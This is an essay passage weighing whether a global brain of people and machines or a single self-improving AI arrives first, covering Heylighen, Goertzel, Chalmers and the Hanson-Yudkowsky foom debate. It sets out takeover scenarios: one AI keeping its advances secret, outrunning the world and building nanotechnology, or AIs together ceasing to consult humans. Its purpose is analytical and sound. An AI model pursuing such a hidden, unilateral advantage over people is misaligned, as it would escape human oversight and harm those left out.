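The web could then use these weights to search. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed "spreading activation", in which a query activates some pages and they pass the activation along their links, sending more along the stronger ones. If each page divides its activation in proportion to the weights in the last column, and a query gives page A an activation of 1, A sends 0.48 to B and 0.52 to C. Once B and C have passed on what they received, C has received 0.89 in total and B 0.80, so the search ranks C first.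 The paper's example is a search about a dog that keeps licking a mirror. There may be no page that mentions this, but activation would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and might reach a page about animals that like to touch glass.

To test the learning rules, Bollen and Heylighen put 150 common English nouns online with random links between them. Visitors saw one word and picked the best association from a list of ten. The list for "mind" began with "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices across the network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". They ran the experiment twice, each time with over 600 volunteers and new random links. The groups of related words that emerged in the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent.

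In the first run, popular words attracted more visitors, which further strengthened the links to them. Almost every path therefore ended in the same cluster, and the network learned little about the words outside it. The second run added the symmetry rule, which reduced the problem by creating links back out of the cluster but did not eliminate it. The method also rewards a page for a click even when the page turns out to be useless. Principia Cybernetica's *Learning Webs* describes later work that would also take into account how interesting readers found each page.

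So the rules work, at least on a small scale. But the network learned that people associate "mind" with "thought", which every volunteer already knew. It collected common knowledge quickly and with no one in charge, which is useful but far from producing an idea that no member could have had.

### Earthweb and the web mind

In Stiegler's novel *Earthweb*, alien robot warships keep attacking Earth, and people all over the world use a network to work out how to stop the next one. The network relies on three tools. Reputation systems record how reliable people have been, so that strangers know whom to trust. Two-way links let the reader of a claim see who has criticised it, whereas an ordinary web page doesn't show which other pages link to it. Betting markets put a price on ideas.

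The markets are the main mechanism. Suppose a bet pays a dollar if a plan succeeds and currently costs 60 cents, which implies roughly a 60 per cent chance of success. An engineer who knows about a fatal flaw can bet against the plan. The price falls, everyone sees that something is wrong, and the engineer makes money if the plan fails. Under Bollen and Heylighen's rules, the engineer's knowledge would count only as one unusual click among thousands. A market makes better use of diversity because it pays people for being right when the majority is wrong. But it needs a result to pay out on, so it suits a question like "Will this plan destroy the ship?" much better than one that nobody can settle for fifty years. Somebody also still has to think of the plan before anyone can bet on it.

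In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from the mid-1990s, Goertzel predicted that the network itself would become a mind. He divided the Internet's history into email and file transfer, then the web, then an "Active Web" full of programs and software agents. In the next stage, which he expected "within a matter of years", these programs would form an overall pattern with memory and thought that nobody had programmed into any one of them. He stressed that clever parts wouldn't be enough, just as randomly wired pieces of brain tissue wouldn't make a working brain.

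The web mind would then develop in two phases. At first it would be separate from people, who would talk to it through their computers. Later it would draw in most or all of humanity and become a collective human and digital mind. In the 2011 interview, Goertzel added that some AIs would use the global brain as a platform to start improving themselves and eventually leave it behind.

Goertzel's first phase is hard to distinguish from an AI running on many computers. Unlike Turchin and Heylighen, who started with people and added machines, Goertzel wanted a machine mind to come first and people to become part of it later. In his account, the superorganism therefore comes after the AI, though he called the whole process the birth of a global mind.

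### What biology requires

Biologists think these transitions are rare and difficult, although Turchin's theory makes them sound almost routine. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2012) acknowledges the difficulty. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss, who found that 17 of 23 groups of single-celled organisms had produced multicellular forms, but only three, the plants, fungi and animals, had developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

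The main obstacle is the free rider. Suppose a group of animals shares its food and one member stops hunting. It eats as well as the others and takes none of the risks, so it tends to leave more offspring. If they inherit its laziness, hunters become rarer with each generation, until everyone goes hungry. A transition therefore needs a way to suppress competition among the parts, and it needs selection to act on the whole, so that groups that cooperate well replace those that don't.

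Animals meet both conditions. The cells in a body share the same genes, and most of them can pass them on only by helping the body reproduce. Ant colonies also meet the conditions, though their workers aren't genetically identical. The workers are sterile or nearly so, and they eat eggs that their sisters lay, so whole nests survive or die out together. Cooperation in insect colonies is not perfect, because worker bees start competing to reproduce when their queen disappears.

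People still compete with those they cooperate with. Heylighen and Campbell listed four things that limit this competition: neighbours who watch each other, moral and religious beliefs, laws, and markets. But neighbours can't watch everyone in a large society, beliefs diverge, the police can't watch every citizen, and markets need laws to stop cheating. Heylighen and Campbell sympathised with Turchin's view of society as a superorganism but ultimately disagreed with it. Their disagreement carries more weight than an outsider's would because Heylighen was one of Turchin's closest colleagues.

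Their argument implies that a superorganism made of machines should be easier to achieve than one made of people. Cells cooperate well because they have the same controls, and copies of a single computer program can be even more alike than cells.

### What would a planet compete against?

Selection at the level of the whole planet is a bigger problem. Heylighen and Campbell could see how city-states and nations had competed, but found no obvious way for selection to act on the entire world. A planetary organism would have no rivals. It would also lack enemies, which most often unite a group, according to the literature on conflict that they reviewed. Stiegler's novel supplies an enemy in the alien warships. The 1993 note by Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin treated the whole cosmos as the arena for evolution, but that can't explain anything that happens on Earth this century.

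Heylighen and Campbell's own theory suggests a better reply. They argued that once a group has shared controls, selection acts mainly on those controls. Planets therefore don't have to compete, because laws, technical standards and institutions can compete on Earth, and people everywhere can adopt the winners. The Internet spread in roughly this way. Once enough networks used its protocols, joining it became more attractive than joining any competitor.

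In his 2012 review, Heylighen described two ways in which cooperation could spread. One was conformity, which was already central to his paper with Campbell. People tend to adopt the views of the majority, and a free rider is usually alone, so the pressure to conform is strong. This still leaves room for the diversity that is needed, because people can follow the same rules about cheating and disagree about nearly everything else. The other mechanism came from the evolutionary theorist John Stewart. A warlord may seize a community to exploit it, then find that it has to prosper if he is to hold off rival warlords. Out of self-interest, he starts to suppress theft and internal fighting.

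There is historical evidence for part of this. Peter Turchin, in *The Great Holocene Transformation*, reports substantial support for the main predictions of cultural multilevel selection, the theory that competition between groups favours customs which help them cooperate. (He is Valentin Turchin's son.)

But a single world system would lack competition between groups. Stewart's warlord behaves well because somebody else might replace him. If he ruled the whole planet, he could let it decay for a long time before anything replaced him. So the reply explains how common rules could spread across the world, but not what would keep them working well afterwards. The most plausible answer is that the parts would have to stay separate enough to try different rules and learn from each other's mistakes, which would make the system much looser than an animal.

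The global brain may be easier to achieve than the rest of the superorganism, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. People who read an encyclopedia without contributing to it take nothing away from those who wrote it, so their free riding is nearly harmless. But writers can still gain by adding lies or advertisements.

### How the forecasts turned out

In the 2011 interview with Goertzel, Heylighen looked back at what he had predicted in 1996. The results were mixed:

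| Technology | Predicted in 1996? | Situation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that learns from users' choices | Yes | Widespread, as recommendation systems on sites such as Amazon and YouTube |
| Access to the network from anywhere | Yes | Widespread, through smartphones |
| Links with formal meanings that let software reason (the "Semantic Web") | Yes | Little impact |
| Wikis, sites that any reader can edit | No | Wikipedia was the largest public store of knowledge ever made |

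Goertzel thought the Semantic Web had failed because few people would label their pages until many others had done so. Heylighen partly agreed, but also blamed forcing a messy world into strict categories. Names and telephone numbers fit such categories easily, but a list of professions goes out of date as new jobs appear and old ones merge. Chatbots can now answer the sort of question the Semantic Web was supposed to answer, but they learned to do this from ordinary text, so they didn't need everyone to label their pages first.

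The first success was only partial. Heylighen had hoped for a web whose links reorganised themselves openly, across millions of computers. In his FAQ he considered a central database of everyone's browsing, but thought it would probably be only a short-term solution because it fitted poorly with a distributed brain. Yet the recommendation systems that succeeded were centralised, and the companies behind them kept their methods secret. In 2011 he called this secrecy a major obstacle to a true global brain.

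He described his failure to predict wikis as an oversight, since they seemed pretty obvious in hindsight. The learning web collected knowledge from people who were just browsing, while Wikipedia relies on people to write it down, and seeing an unfinished article prompts the next reader to improve it. Wikipedia is probably the best early example of a large group producing something that none of its members could have made alone. But Heylighen wrote a year later that it was still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

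In 2011, Heylighen also made a new forecast that progress towards the global brain would follow an S-curve, with rapid growth at first, then steady growth, then a halt. He suspected that the steady phase had begun around 2000, and that inventions would keep arriving but no longer at an ever-increasing speed. AI has since advanced much faster than that would suggest.

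## Can one AI system outgrow the network it learns from?

In a hard takeoff, one AI becomes far more capable than the rest of the world. Heylighen thought no machine could do that, because it would always need the rest of the world's knowledge, and whatever it learned would make the rest of the world smarter too.

To outgrow the network, an AI would have to keep learning without much outside help and keep its improvements from competitors. It could do one without the other. An AI that taught itself everything might never get far ahead because its discoveries leaked every week, and a secretive project might be well ahead but still need everyone else's data and chips. Heylighen argued mainly about dependence on others, while Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about locality, or whether improvements stay within one project.

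### A brain in a vat

Heylighen was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper *The Singularity* (2010) restated Good's intelligence explosion for an academic audience. Chalmers argued that there will be human-level AI, which will lead to AI above the human level, and then to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, barring a catastrophe or a decision to stop. That is far slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, but it relies on the same feedback.

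Heylighen replied in 2012, in an article whose title declared that a brain in a vat cannot break out. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. Intelligence needs rich and constant contact with a complicated world.
2. Values, which tell a mind what is worth doing, come from lived experience.
3. A closed system uses up the improvements it can find and then stagnates.
4. Any advance that makes one machine more intelligent also makes the network more intelligent.

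If the first three hold, an AI on its own can't become superintelligent. If the fourth holds, a well-connected AI can't get ahead of the network, because the network gains whatever the AI gains. If all four hold, superintelligence could arise only as a global brain.

Heylighen had explained the first premise a year earlier, in his interview with Goertzel. He said that the more information flows between a mind and its surroundings, the more problems it can solve. The widest channel he could think of was all of humanity, with smartphones as its senses. If many people stand in front of the same building and ask their phones who designed it, the network learns that the building would benefit from a sign. An AI without such a channel would never learn this. He didn't much care where the AI ran, just as people don't care where Google keeps its computers.

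*The Singularity*, Chalmers's reply to 26 commentaries on his article of the same main title, counts Heylighen among about seven outright sceptics. Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings. That would also address Heylighen's worry about values, which he based only on the claim that values need a rich environment. Chalmers guessed that all this might take an extra century for an AI that copies a human brain.

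Chalmers was right that the first three premises rule out only a sealed box. But an AI that grows up among other intelligent systems and absorbs their culture is already in something like a network, so his answer concedes a lot. It also leaves the fourth premise standing. In the same reply, he addressed Hanson's point that human intelligence was rising anyway, through culture and through IQ scores that go up by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that the scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person, and he saw little reason to expect culture to close that gap within centuries either. People alone are therefore too slow to keep up with the machines Chalmers had in mind, and the network could keep up only by absorbing those machines.

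### The network as an incubator

In the 2011 interview, Heylighen supported his case with the example of Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He suspected that Watson would have little practical use without the huge store of facts and texts that millions of people had written, and that the same would be true of the AI Goertzel was building.

Goertzel agreed about Watson, but thought it a poor model for real AI because it just looked things up. A real AI would think about what it read, as people do, disagree with it and sometimes arrive at an idea that was in none of the books. It would even question whether one plus one makes two, he said, teasing Heylighen, who had mentioned earlier that he had questioned this since he was fourteen. Goertzel expected AIs to start out closely tied to the global brain and to come to dominate it as they became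 more intelligent than people. He thought some AIs would then stay with humanity and advance at a pace people could follow, while others would go off on their own and advance much faster.

Heylighen's account of himself supports Goertzel here. He estimated that people get more than 99.9 per cent of their beliefs and attitudes from others, yet he had learned to question them. A person can get nearly all their ideas from a culture and still think of something new to it. But no one, however original, has ever outgrown a whole civilisation. The comparison therefore shows only that needing the network to start is different from needing it to continue, and nearly all of Heylighen's evidence was about needing it to start.

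### What language models kept from the network

Neither of them described anything much like a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers start with random numbers, run the program on a large share of what people have written, and adjust the numbers to improve its guesses. Further training turns the model into an assistant or an AI agent.

Heylighen told Goertzel that a local AI could solve few real problems without the trillions of pieces of data that people had put on the Internet. He was right about the need for that data, since no company has built a capable general model without it.

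Heylighen was wrong that the AI would afterwards need constant contact with the world through "feelers" in every branch of the network. A language model processes the written record during training and keeps a compressed version of it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, fits on one hard disk and can write a program or work through a proof on a computer with no Internet connection, although it has no body and never had a childhood. Learning about the world from other people's descriptions made much more possible than Heylighen's account of stand-alone AI allowed.

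Values are harder to judge. A model learns from its training text what people tend to want, and its developers then reward it for behaving as they would like. This works well enough for an agent to pursue a task over many steps, though not always in the way its developers intended. Heylighen could fairly answer that the model's values still come from lived experience, even though that experience was other people's.

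So his first premise holds for building a model and is much weaker for running one, though it still has some force there. A model's knowledge goes out of date, which is one reason agents search the web, and a model can't learn from old text alone whether a new drug works.

### Answers a machine can check

A model that only imitates people's writing is unlikely to become much better than those people. Developers now get round this by training models on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, and another program marks each attempt by comparing the result with a known answer, running the code, or checking a proof line by line. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. Models can also invent the problems, in which case people may supply little more than the marking program.

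The method still needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 5 per cent of the time. In 64 attempts it has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one right, which gives the training something to reinforce. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and most of the computing time is wasted. Yudkowsky's climber on the ladder had the same difficulty. Training on human text makes the model good enough to begin learning from its own attempts, and after that it may be able to improve without any more text.

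The extreme case is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. In 2017 it learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and within a day it was better than any human. This is a clear counterexample to Heylighen's third premise. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, just as the axioms of arithmetic determine what follows from them, but working out the consequences can produce knowledge that nobody had. A closed system on fixed hardware may still eventually reach a fixed point, as Heylighen's supercompiler does, but that point can be far above the best human.

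The premise still holds for questions that can only be answered by observing the world. No program can work out from first principles whether a drug is safe or a treaty will hold, so an AI has to ask people, run experiments or wait. AI research falls somewhere in between, because a program can score a new model automatically, but only after somebody has trained it, which takes chips and time.

Goertzel's incubator therefore describes mathematics and programming better than Heylighen's feelers do, but the feelers describe medicine and politics better. A hard takeoff that ran entirely on checkable problems would produce a superb mathematician and programmer. That system would still have a lot to learn before it met the definition of superintelligence, which requires being far better than people in *practically every* field.

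### Was every earlier jump social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend the network's side with a historical argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think each earlier explosion of intelligence created a new social unit that could think, rather than upgrading individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to rediscover all of it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy later stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

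Evans and colleagues, writing in *Science*, see language models as the next step, "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". They call the idea of a single mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. According to MPCR Lab's *Schneider*, the philosopher Susan Schneider similarly argues that today's language models may be early components of a global brain that links people, cloud platforms and everyday devices.

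This is a persuasive description of where language models came from, but it has a weakness as a forecast. Joining a group was the only quick way for a primate to get past the limits of one brain, because it couldn't add a second brain or copy what it knew into another primate's head. An AI can get more computers, so the old pattern may reflect a restriction that no longer applies.

The history is also less one-sided than the article makes it seem. Chimpanzees live in groups too, and no group of them has built up anything like human culture. Individual human brains had to differ in some way before language could make that culture possible. Group life may well have favoured those brains, in which case the two causes reinforced each other and we can't tell from the record which mattered more.

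Evans and colleagues use "social" so broadly that it is hard to say what would refute their argument. They count the internal debates of a single reasoning model, which appear even when training rewards only correct answers, as a kind of society. They also count an agent that copies itself and divides the work among the copies. But an isolated seed AI could do both. If it then became superintelligent in a week, its success would count as social under their definition, even though their argument was meant to rule out such an event.

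Researchers could test whether contact with outsiders helps an AI system improve by giving two copies of the same model equal computing power. They would seal one off with its own copies and a set of programs that grade its work, and let the other exchange ideas with people and with AIs from other developers. If the sealed system kept pace over several rounds of improvement, including on problems outside mathematics and programming, Evans and colleagues would be wrong on the point that matters for the order of the two transitions. If it fell steadily behind, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Companies have little commercial reason to run this comparison, since they can use both methods at once.

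### Engelbart's tools

An AI that could do without other people's knowledge would still be only one of many if everyone had a similar one. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether that would happen on a blog in late 2008, and later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, explosive rise in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky remarked that most of his critics objected to the speed he expected, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that the rise would happen in one place.

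Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the best versions to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped make better tools, but he counted no more than three times in history when this changed the growth rate of the world economy.

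Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Hanson thought it hard to imagine a better candidate for a takeoff driven by better tools. Yet the team had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, when Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he doubted that a look at modern software would have saved the project.

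Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart had no chance of taking over, but for a different reason: the tools never helped with the part of the work that mattered. A word processor saves typing, while the hard part of writing happens in the brain. If typing is only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent. Yudkowsky imagined a boost of 50 per cent that leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. Together, these would make a team about 1.67 times as productive, which is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

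He added a point about locality that is easy to put into a formula. Let *s* be the share of the progress a project uses that it makes itself, and let *m* be how many times more productive it becomes. If the outside world carries on as before, the project's total rate of progress is multiplied by

(1 − s) + sm

In Yudkowsky's example, a project that makes 1 per cent of its own progress becomes 50 per cent more productive, which speeds it up by only 0.5 per cent. If it became ten times as productive, it would still advance only 1.09 times as fast. A project that makes half of its own progress would advance 5.5 times as fast with the same tenfold gain. So the less a project relies on others for its progress, the more it benefits from becoming more productive.

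Engelbart's work is a fair test of whether tools alone can produce a local takeoff, and his did not. It isn't much of a test of whether an AI that also does the thinking could produce one, as both men recognized. They disagreed about whether such an AI would be a new kind of thing or just a better tool.

### Content, design and trade

Hanson divided an AI into its architecture, the few basic choices everything else depends on, and its content, the many smaller things it knows and can do. Content comes from many people, who can sell or copy it. If AIs improve mostly by gathering content, the whole industry may grow very quickly, but no single project will get far ahead.

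He asked how many deep insights about architecture one project would need. Twenty that each doubled the AI's ability would multiply it by about a million. But the world has more than eight billion people, so an AI that started at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match them all. Yudkowsky did not accept that it had to match them. He thought an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold from the point where self-improvement took off would be enough for the AI to invent nanotechnology and go on from there.

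Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed in common-sense facts by hand. Lenat had decided that his earlier program EURISKO learned slowly because it knew too little. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless. He said if someone replaced all its English words with random symbols, almost nothing in the program would show what the words had meant. He thought that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that a well-designed mind would need little data and only a small group of teachers to begin with.

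He had two reasons to expect improvements to stay local. The first was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two programs that each learn what an apple is will store the idea differently, even if they run the same code, and programs with different designs will have even less in common. He thought an AI could therefore learn something from scratch more easily than it could import it. Hanson replied that dreamers always start with incompatible designs, while commercial products settle on common standards, as happened with most new technologies.

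The second was that an AI might take over its own supply chain. Engelbart had to buy chips and electricity from others and couldn't improve either. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which nanotechnology can build anything on the spot and researchers are digital copies of human brains, running ten thousand times faster. A lead of fifty minutes would then be worth nearly a year of research, so countries that began level would soon move apart. Hanson replied with an old essay on what he called dreams of autarky, futurists' habit of imagining self-sufficient space colonies and factories. He argued that isolated groups do become more capable over time, but groups that trade become even more capable.

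Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that earlier projects had kept secrets for two years.

### Which of them does the 2026 industry resemble?

| | Hanson expected | Yudkowsky expected | The industry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
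| Source of ability | Content from many people | Deep insights into design | Vast amounts of text and computing power |
| Designs | Common standards | Incompatible projects | Mostly variants of one published design, the transformer |
| Range of each AI | Many specialised programs | One general mind | General models that do many kinds of work |
| Learning from another AI | Easy, through trade | Very hard | Often easy |
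| Supplies | From the world economy | Eventually its own | Chips and electricity from other companies |

Neither man foresaw how developers would build today's AI systems. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data fed into the right mathematical design, but language models come quite close to that description. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. He also mocked the plan of running them on a giant computer without understanding how intelligence works, which is roughly the approach the industry has taken.

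Hanson was nearly right about trade, though for a reason he didn't give. The internal numbers of two models are as incompatible as Yudkowsky said, but one model can learn from text the other writes. DeepSeek trained smaller models designed by Alibaba and Meta on text from R1, and these became much better at reasoning. Researchers also change jobs and publish papers, and models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by months. Competitors can copy a great deal even when a company tries to stop them.

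Yudkowsky was right about generality. He compared human ability to the output of a whole economy, and thought an AI with human skill in one demanding job would also be able to learn others, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. Hanson had written in 1999 that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a person in conversation, but the conversational programs came first.

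Yudkowsky also listed the paths AI might take. In one, programmers with only partial understanding smoothly raise a mind towards human ability. The mind can't improve itself much, and it already uses so much hardware that adding more won't set off an intelligence explosion. He thought this path unlikely and said that if it happened, it would count against his view to some degree. This path describes the first years of language models well. He entirely ruled out that such a mind could pass the smartest humans and still improve only smoothly.

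That depends on who does the research, and the industry is moving towards Yudkowsky's view. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that, in August 2026, leading AI developers said machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution. The developers have products to sell and may exaggerate. If they are right, though, a company's models are starting to do work that used to require many people outside the company, which raises both *s* and *m* in the formula. The company would still have to buy its chips. So the industry today looks more like Hanson's world. The trend most likely to change that is AI speeding up its own development, which Yudkowsky cared about most.

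### Trade that leaves people out

Yudkowsky also argued that even if he was wrong about locality and AIs shared every improvement with each other, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. People would then be like a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. If AIs thought thousands of times faster than people, they would hardly spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to someone just to get a slow answer that was probably wrong. He told Hanson it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't outrun each other than that they wouldn't together outrun humanity.

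Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that they would put those institutions at risk if they turned on people. This gives AIs a reason to respect people's property, but not to consult people, who do part of the thinking in Heylighen's global brain.

Heylighen's fourth premise is weakest here. An advance in one machine probably helps the network, but it helps the other machines more directly than the people. For now people also gain a lot, because a language model can explain its results in plain words and do work on request. Yudkowsky left this out when he pictured humans as slow as statues. If people stop gaining enough in this way, low locality will still prevent any single AI from winning, but it won't produce the superorganism that Heylighen had in mind.

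## What would count as arrival?

We can't say which transition came first without a threshold for when each has arrived. Suppose AI systems from many companies share every improvement and quickly surpass humans, as Yudkowsky thought they might. Someone who expected a hard takeoff could say it had happened because machines had surpassed humans, while someone who expected a global brain could say the global brain had arrived because no single machine was in charge.

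Heylighen and Goertzel could have watched the same events and disagreed about which transition had occurred. In their 2011 interview, Goertzel quoted a message in which Heylighen said he believed in the Singularity as a near-term jump in intelligence, but thought it was best understood as a global brain and did not expect superintelligent, autonomous computers. Goertzel expected both a global brain and such computers, and considered the global brain part of the Singularity.

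### Two disputes in Brussels

Goertzel recalled two main disputes among supporters of the global brain at the 2001 workshop in Brussels. Some participants thought the global brain already existed in roughly the sense it ever would, while others expected a sharp change to bring it about in a much stronger sense. They also disagreed about whether it would emerge unplanned from technology and social life or some group would have to engineer it.

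If the global brain already existed in 2001, it came before any working seed AI, but if a sharp change still lay ahead, either could have come first. The dispute about engineering matters because a team that builds something can say when it is finished, whereas people might recognise an unplanned superorganism only in hindsight. An engineered one might also need advanced AI as a component, in which case the AI would have to come first. Goertzel had proposed at the workshop that an AI could serve as the global brain's "global workspace", a central place from which a mind broadcasts a difficult problem to all its parts.

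Heylighen told Goertzel that he was "nicely in the middle" on both disputes. He thought the global brain was partly there already but still had some spectacular surprises to come, and that it would be partly spontaneous and partly engineered. This is probably right, but it doesn't give a date. In 2012 he said the global brain had arguably passed human level already, which raises the question of how anyone could tell.

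### Hedgehogs and magpies

A year before that remark, Heylighen had told Goertzel that it was hopeless to look for a measure of intelligence that covered both people and the global brain. He thought intelligence was at best a partial order, which means that only some pairs can be ranked. A hedgehog and a magpie can each solve problems that the other can't, so neither is more intelligent. IQ tests work for people because people can solve much the same kinds of problem.

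A partial order still lets us rank one system above another if it can solve everything the other can and more. The global brain contains people, so in principle it can solve whatever any one of them can. This supports Heylighen's remark, but a well-run village would pass the same test, so passing it is not much of an achievement. The test doesn't help us compare the global brain with a self-improving AI that works apart from it.

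Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a single scale for all systems. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything from a coin-guessing game to chess, as long as a computer could in principle simulate it. The intelligence of a system π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the system's expected total reward there, which is at most 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, and a simple program that records which actions brought rewards would score higher.

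The shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change how two systems rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that if nothing restricts the choice of machine, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine.

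They also proved that no system can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Their proof finds a point where the two systems act differently, then constructs an environment that rewards the supposedly worse one forever and gives the other nothing. So over all computable problems, no system ranks above any other until someone decides how much each problem counts. But these environments are built for the proof, and nobody needs an AI that does well in them. The theorem is a good reason to compare systems on problems people care about, but not to think that a person and a hedgehog are equally intelligent.

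Heylighen also objected that nobody can list all possible problems, because the more you know, the more problems you can think of. Goertzel answered that mathematicians could simply take all computable ones, but conceded that this was a bit remote from real-world intelligence. The weights make it even more remote. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. A global brain and a superintelligence would compete on problems such as curing a disease or running an economy, which presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe.

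### Changing the winner by changing the weights

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a more general kind of measure that allows any non-negative weights. Suppose we use one to compare a single AI with a network of people and their tools on three types of problem, using invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Problem type | Single AI | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and programs | 0.9 | 0.5 |
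| Laboratory research | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Settling disputes between people | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2** | **0.68** | **0.58** |
| **Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4** | **0.46** | **0.66** |

The AI wins if proofs and programs count for 60 per cent of the total, and the network wins if they count for 20 per cent. If the other two types share the remaining weight equally, the two systems tie at about 47 per cent. Changing the weights can therefore change which system leads even if neither improves, so a mathematician and a diplomat could agree on the facts and still disagree about which system was ahead.

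But if the AI's scores rose to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.85, it would win with any weights, because it would be better at all three types. Anyone setting a threshold that compares two systems should therefore choose the problems in advance and require a win on every one. The definition of superintelligence already comes close to this, since it covers practically every field.

### Thresholds for the superorganism

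The easiest threshold is that the network solves problems no individual can. This fits Heylighen's description of the global brain to Goertzel. The global brain would suggest solutions to whatever a person or humanity needed to do, and these would improve until any individual's intelligence "pales in comparison". People and their tools passed a loose version of this threshold long ago, since no individual can build an airliner. A strict version would require an idea that no individual could have had, and Yudkowsky thought an Earthweb could never produce one. Proving that nobody could have had a particular idea would be very hard, so only the loose version is easy to apply.

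A harder threshold would be the point at which the network directs its members more than they direct it. Heylighen told Goertzel that people would get as much freedom from the global brain as they wanted. He compared it to a search engine, which offers a long list of results, but noted that people often take the first one without looking at the next. If the unnoticed influence of culture counts as direction, though, the network passed this threshold in prehistory.

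Goertzel distinguished a fairly chaotic environment that influences us from a well-organised entity that influences us with a purpose. The threshold for arrival should count only the second kind of influence. Researchers could measure some of it by changing a network's recommendations at random and seeing how many people act differently. They could also measure how much the recommendations change when people ask for something else. These two results have no common unit, so any test needs a convention. One possible convention is that the superorganism has arrived when people follow the network in most of their important decisions and have no practical way to change how it advises them.

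The most demanding threshold is that the network acts as one agent with its own goals. Under Heylighen's philosophy, this would be too easy to meet, because every action counts as implicitly directed at a goal. He conceded to Goertzel that this could be read to imply that even rocks and clouds are intentional agents, though he found that reading misleading. A more useful test is whether the network keeps pursuing an aim after its members have changed, and even when most of them would prefer something else.

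A very capable global brain might never pass this test. Human brains can broadcast only one difficult problem at a time, which forces them to choose. Heylighen saw no reason for the global brain to have such a bottleneck, since billions of people and computers can work on many problems at once. He thought it would need to alert everybody only occasionally, for example about a pandemic. Goertzel suspected that problems far too hard for any individual might create a bottleneck. If Heylighen was right, the global brain could keep getting better at solving problems without becoming much more like a single agent.

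### Thresholds for takeoff

The lowest takeoff threshold is that AI does most AI research. Passing it could mark the start of a hard takeoff, but a soft takeoff would pass it too. The word "most" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each day of human work. By working time, AI was already doing about three quarters of the research there, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. A better test is therefore whether AI chooses, runs and judges most of the experiments behind the next model.

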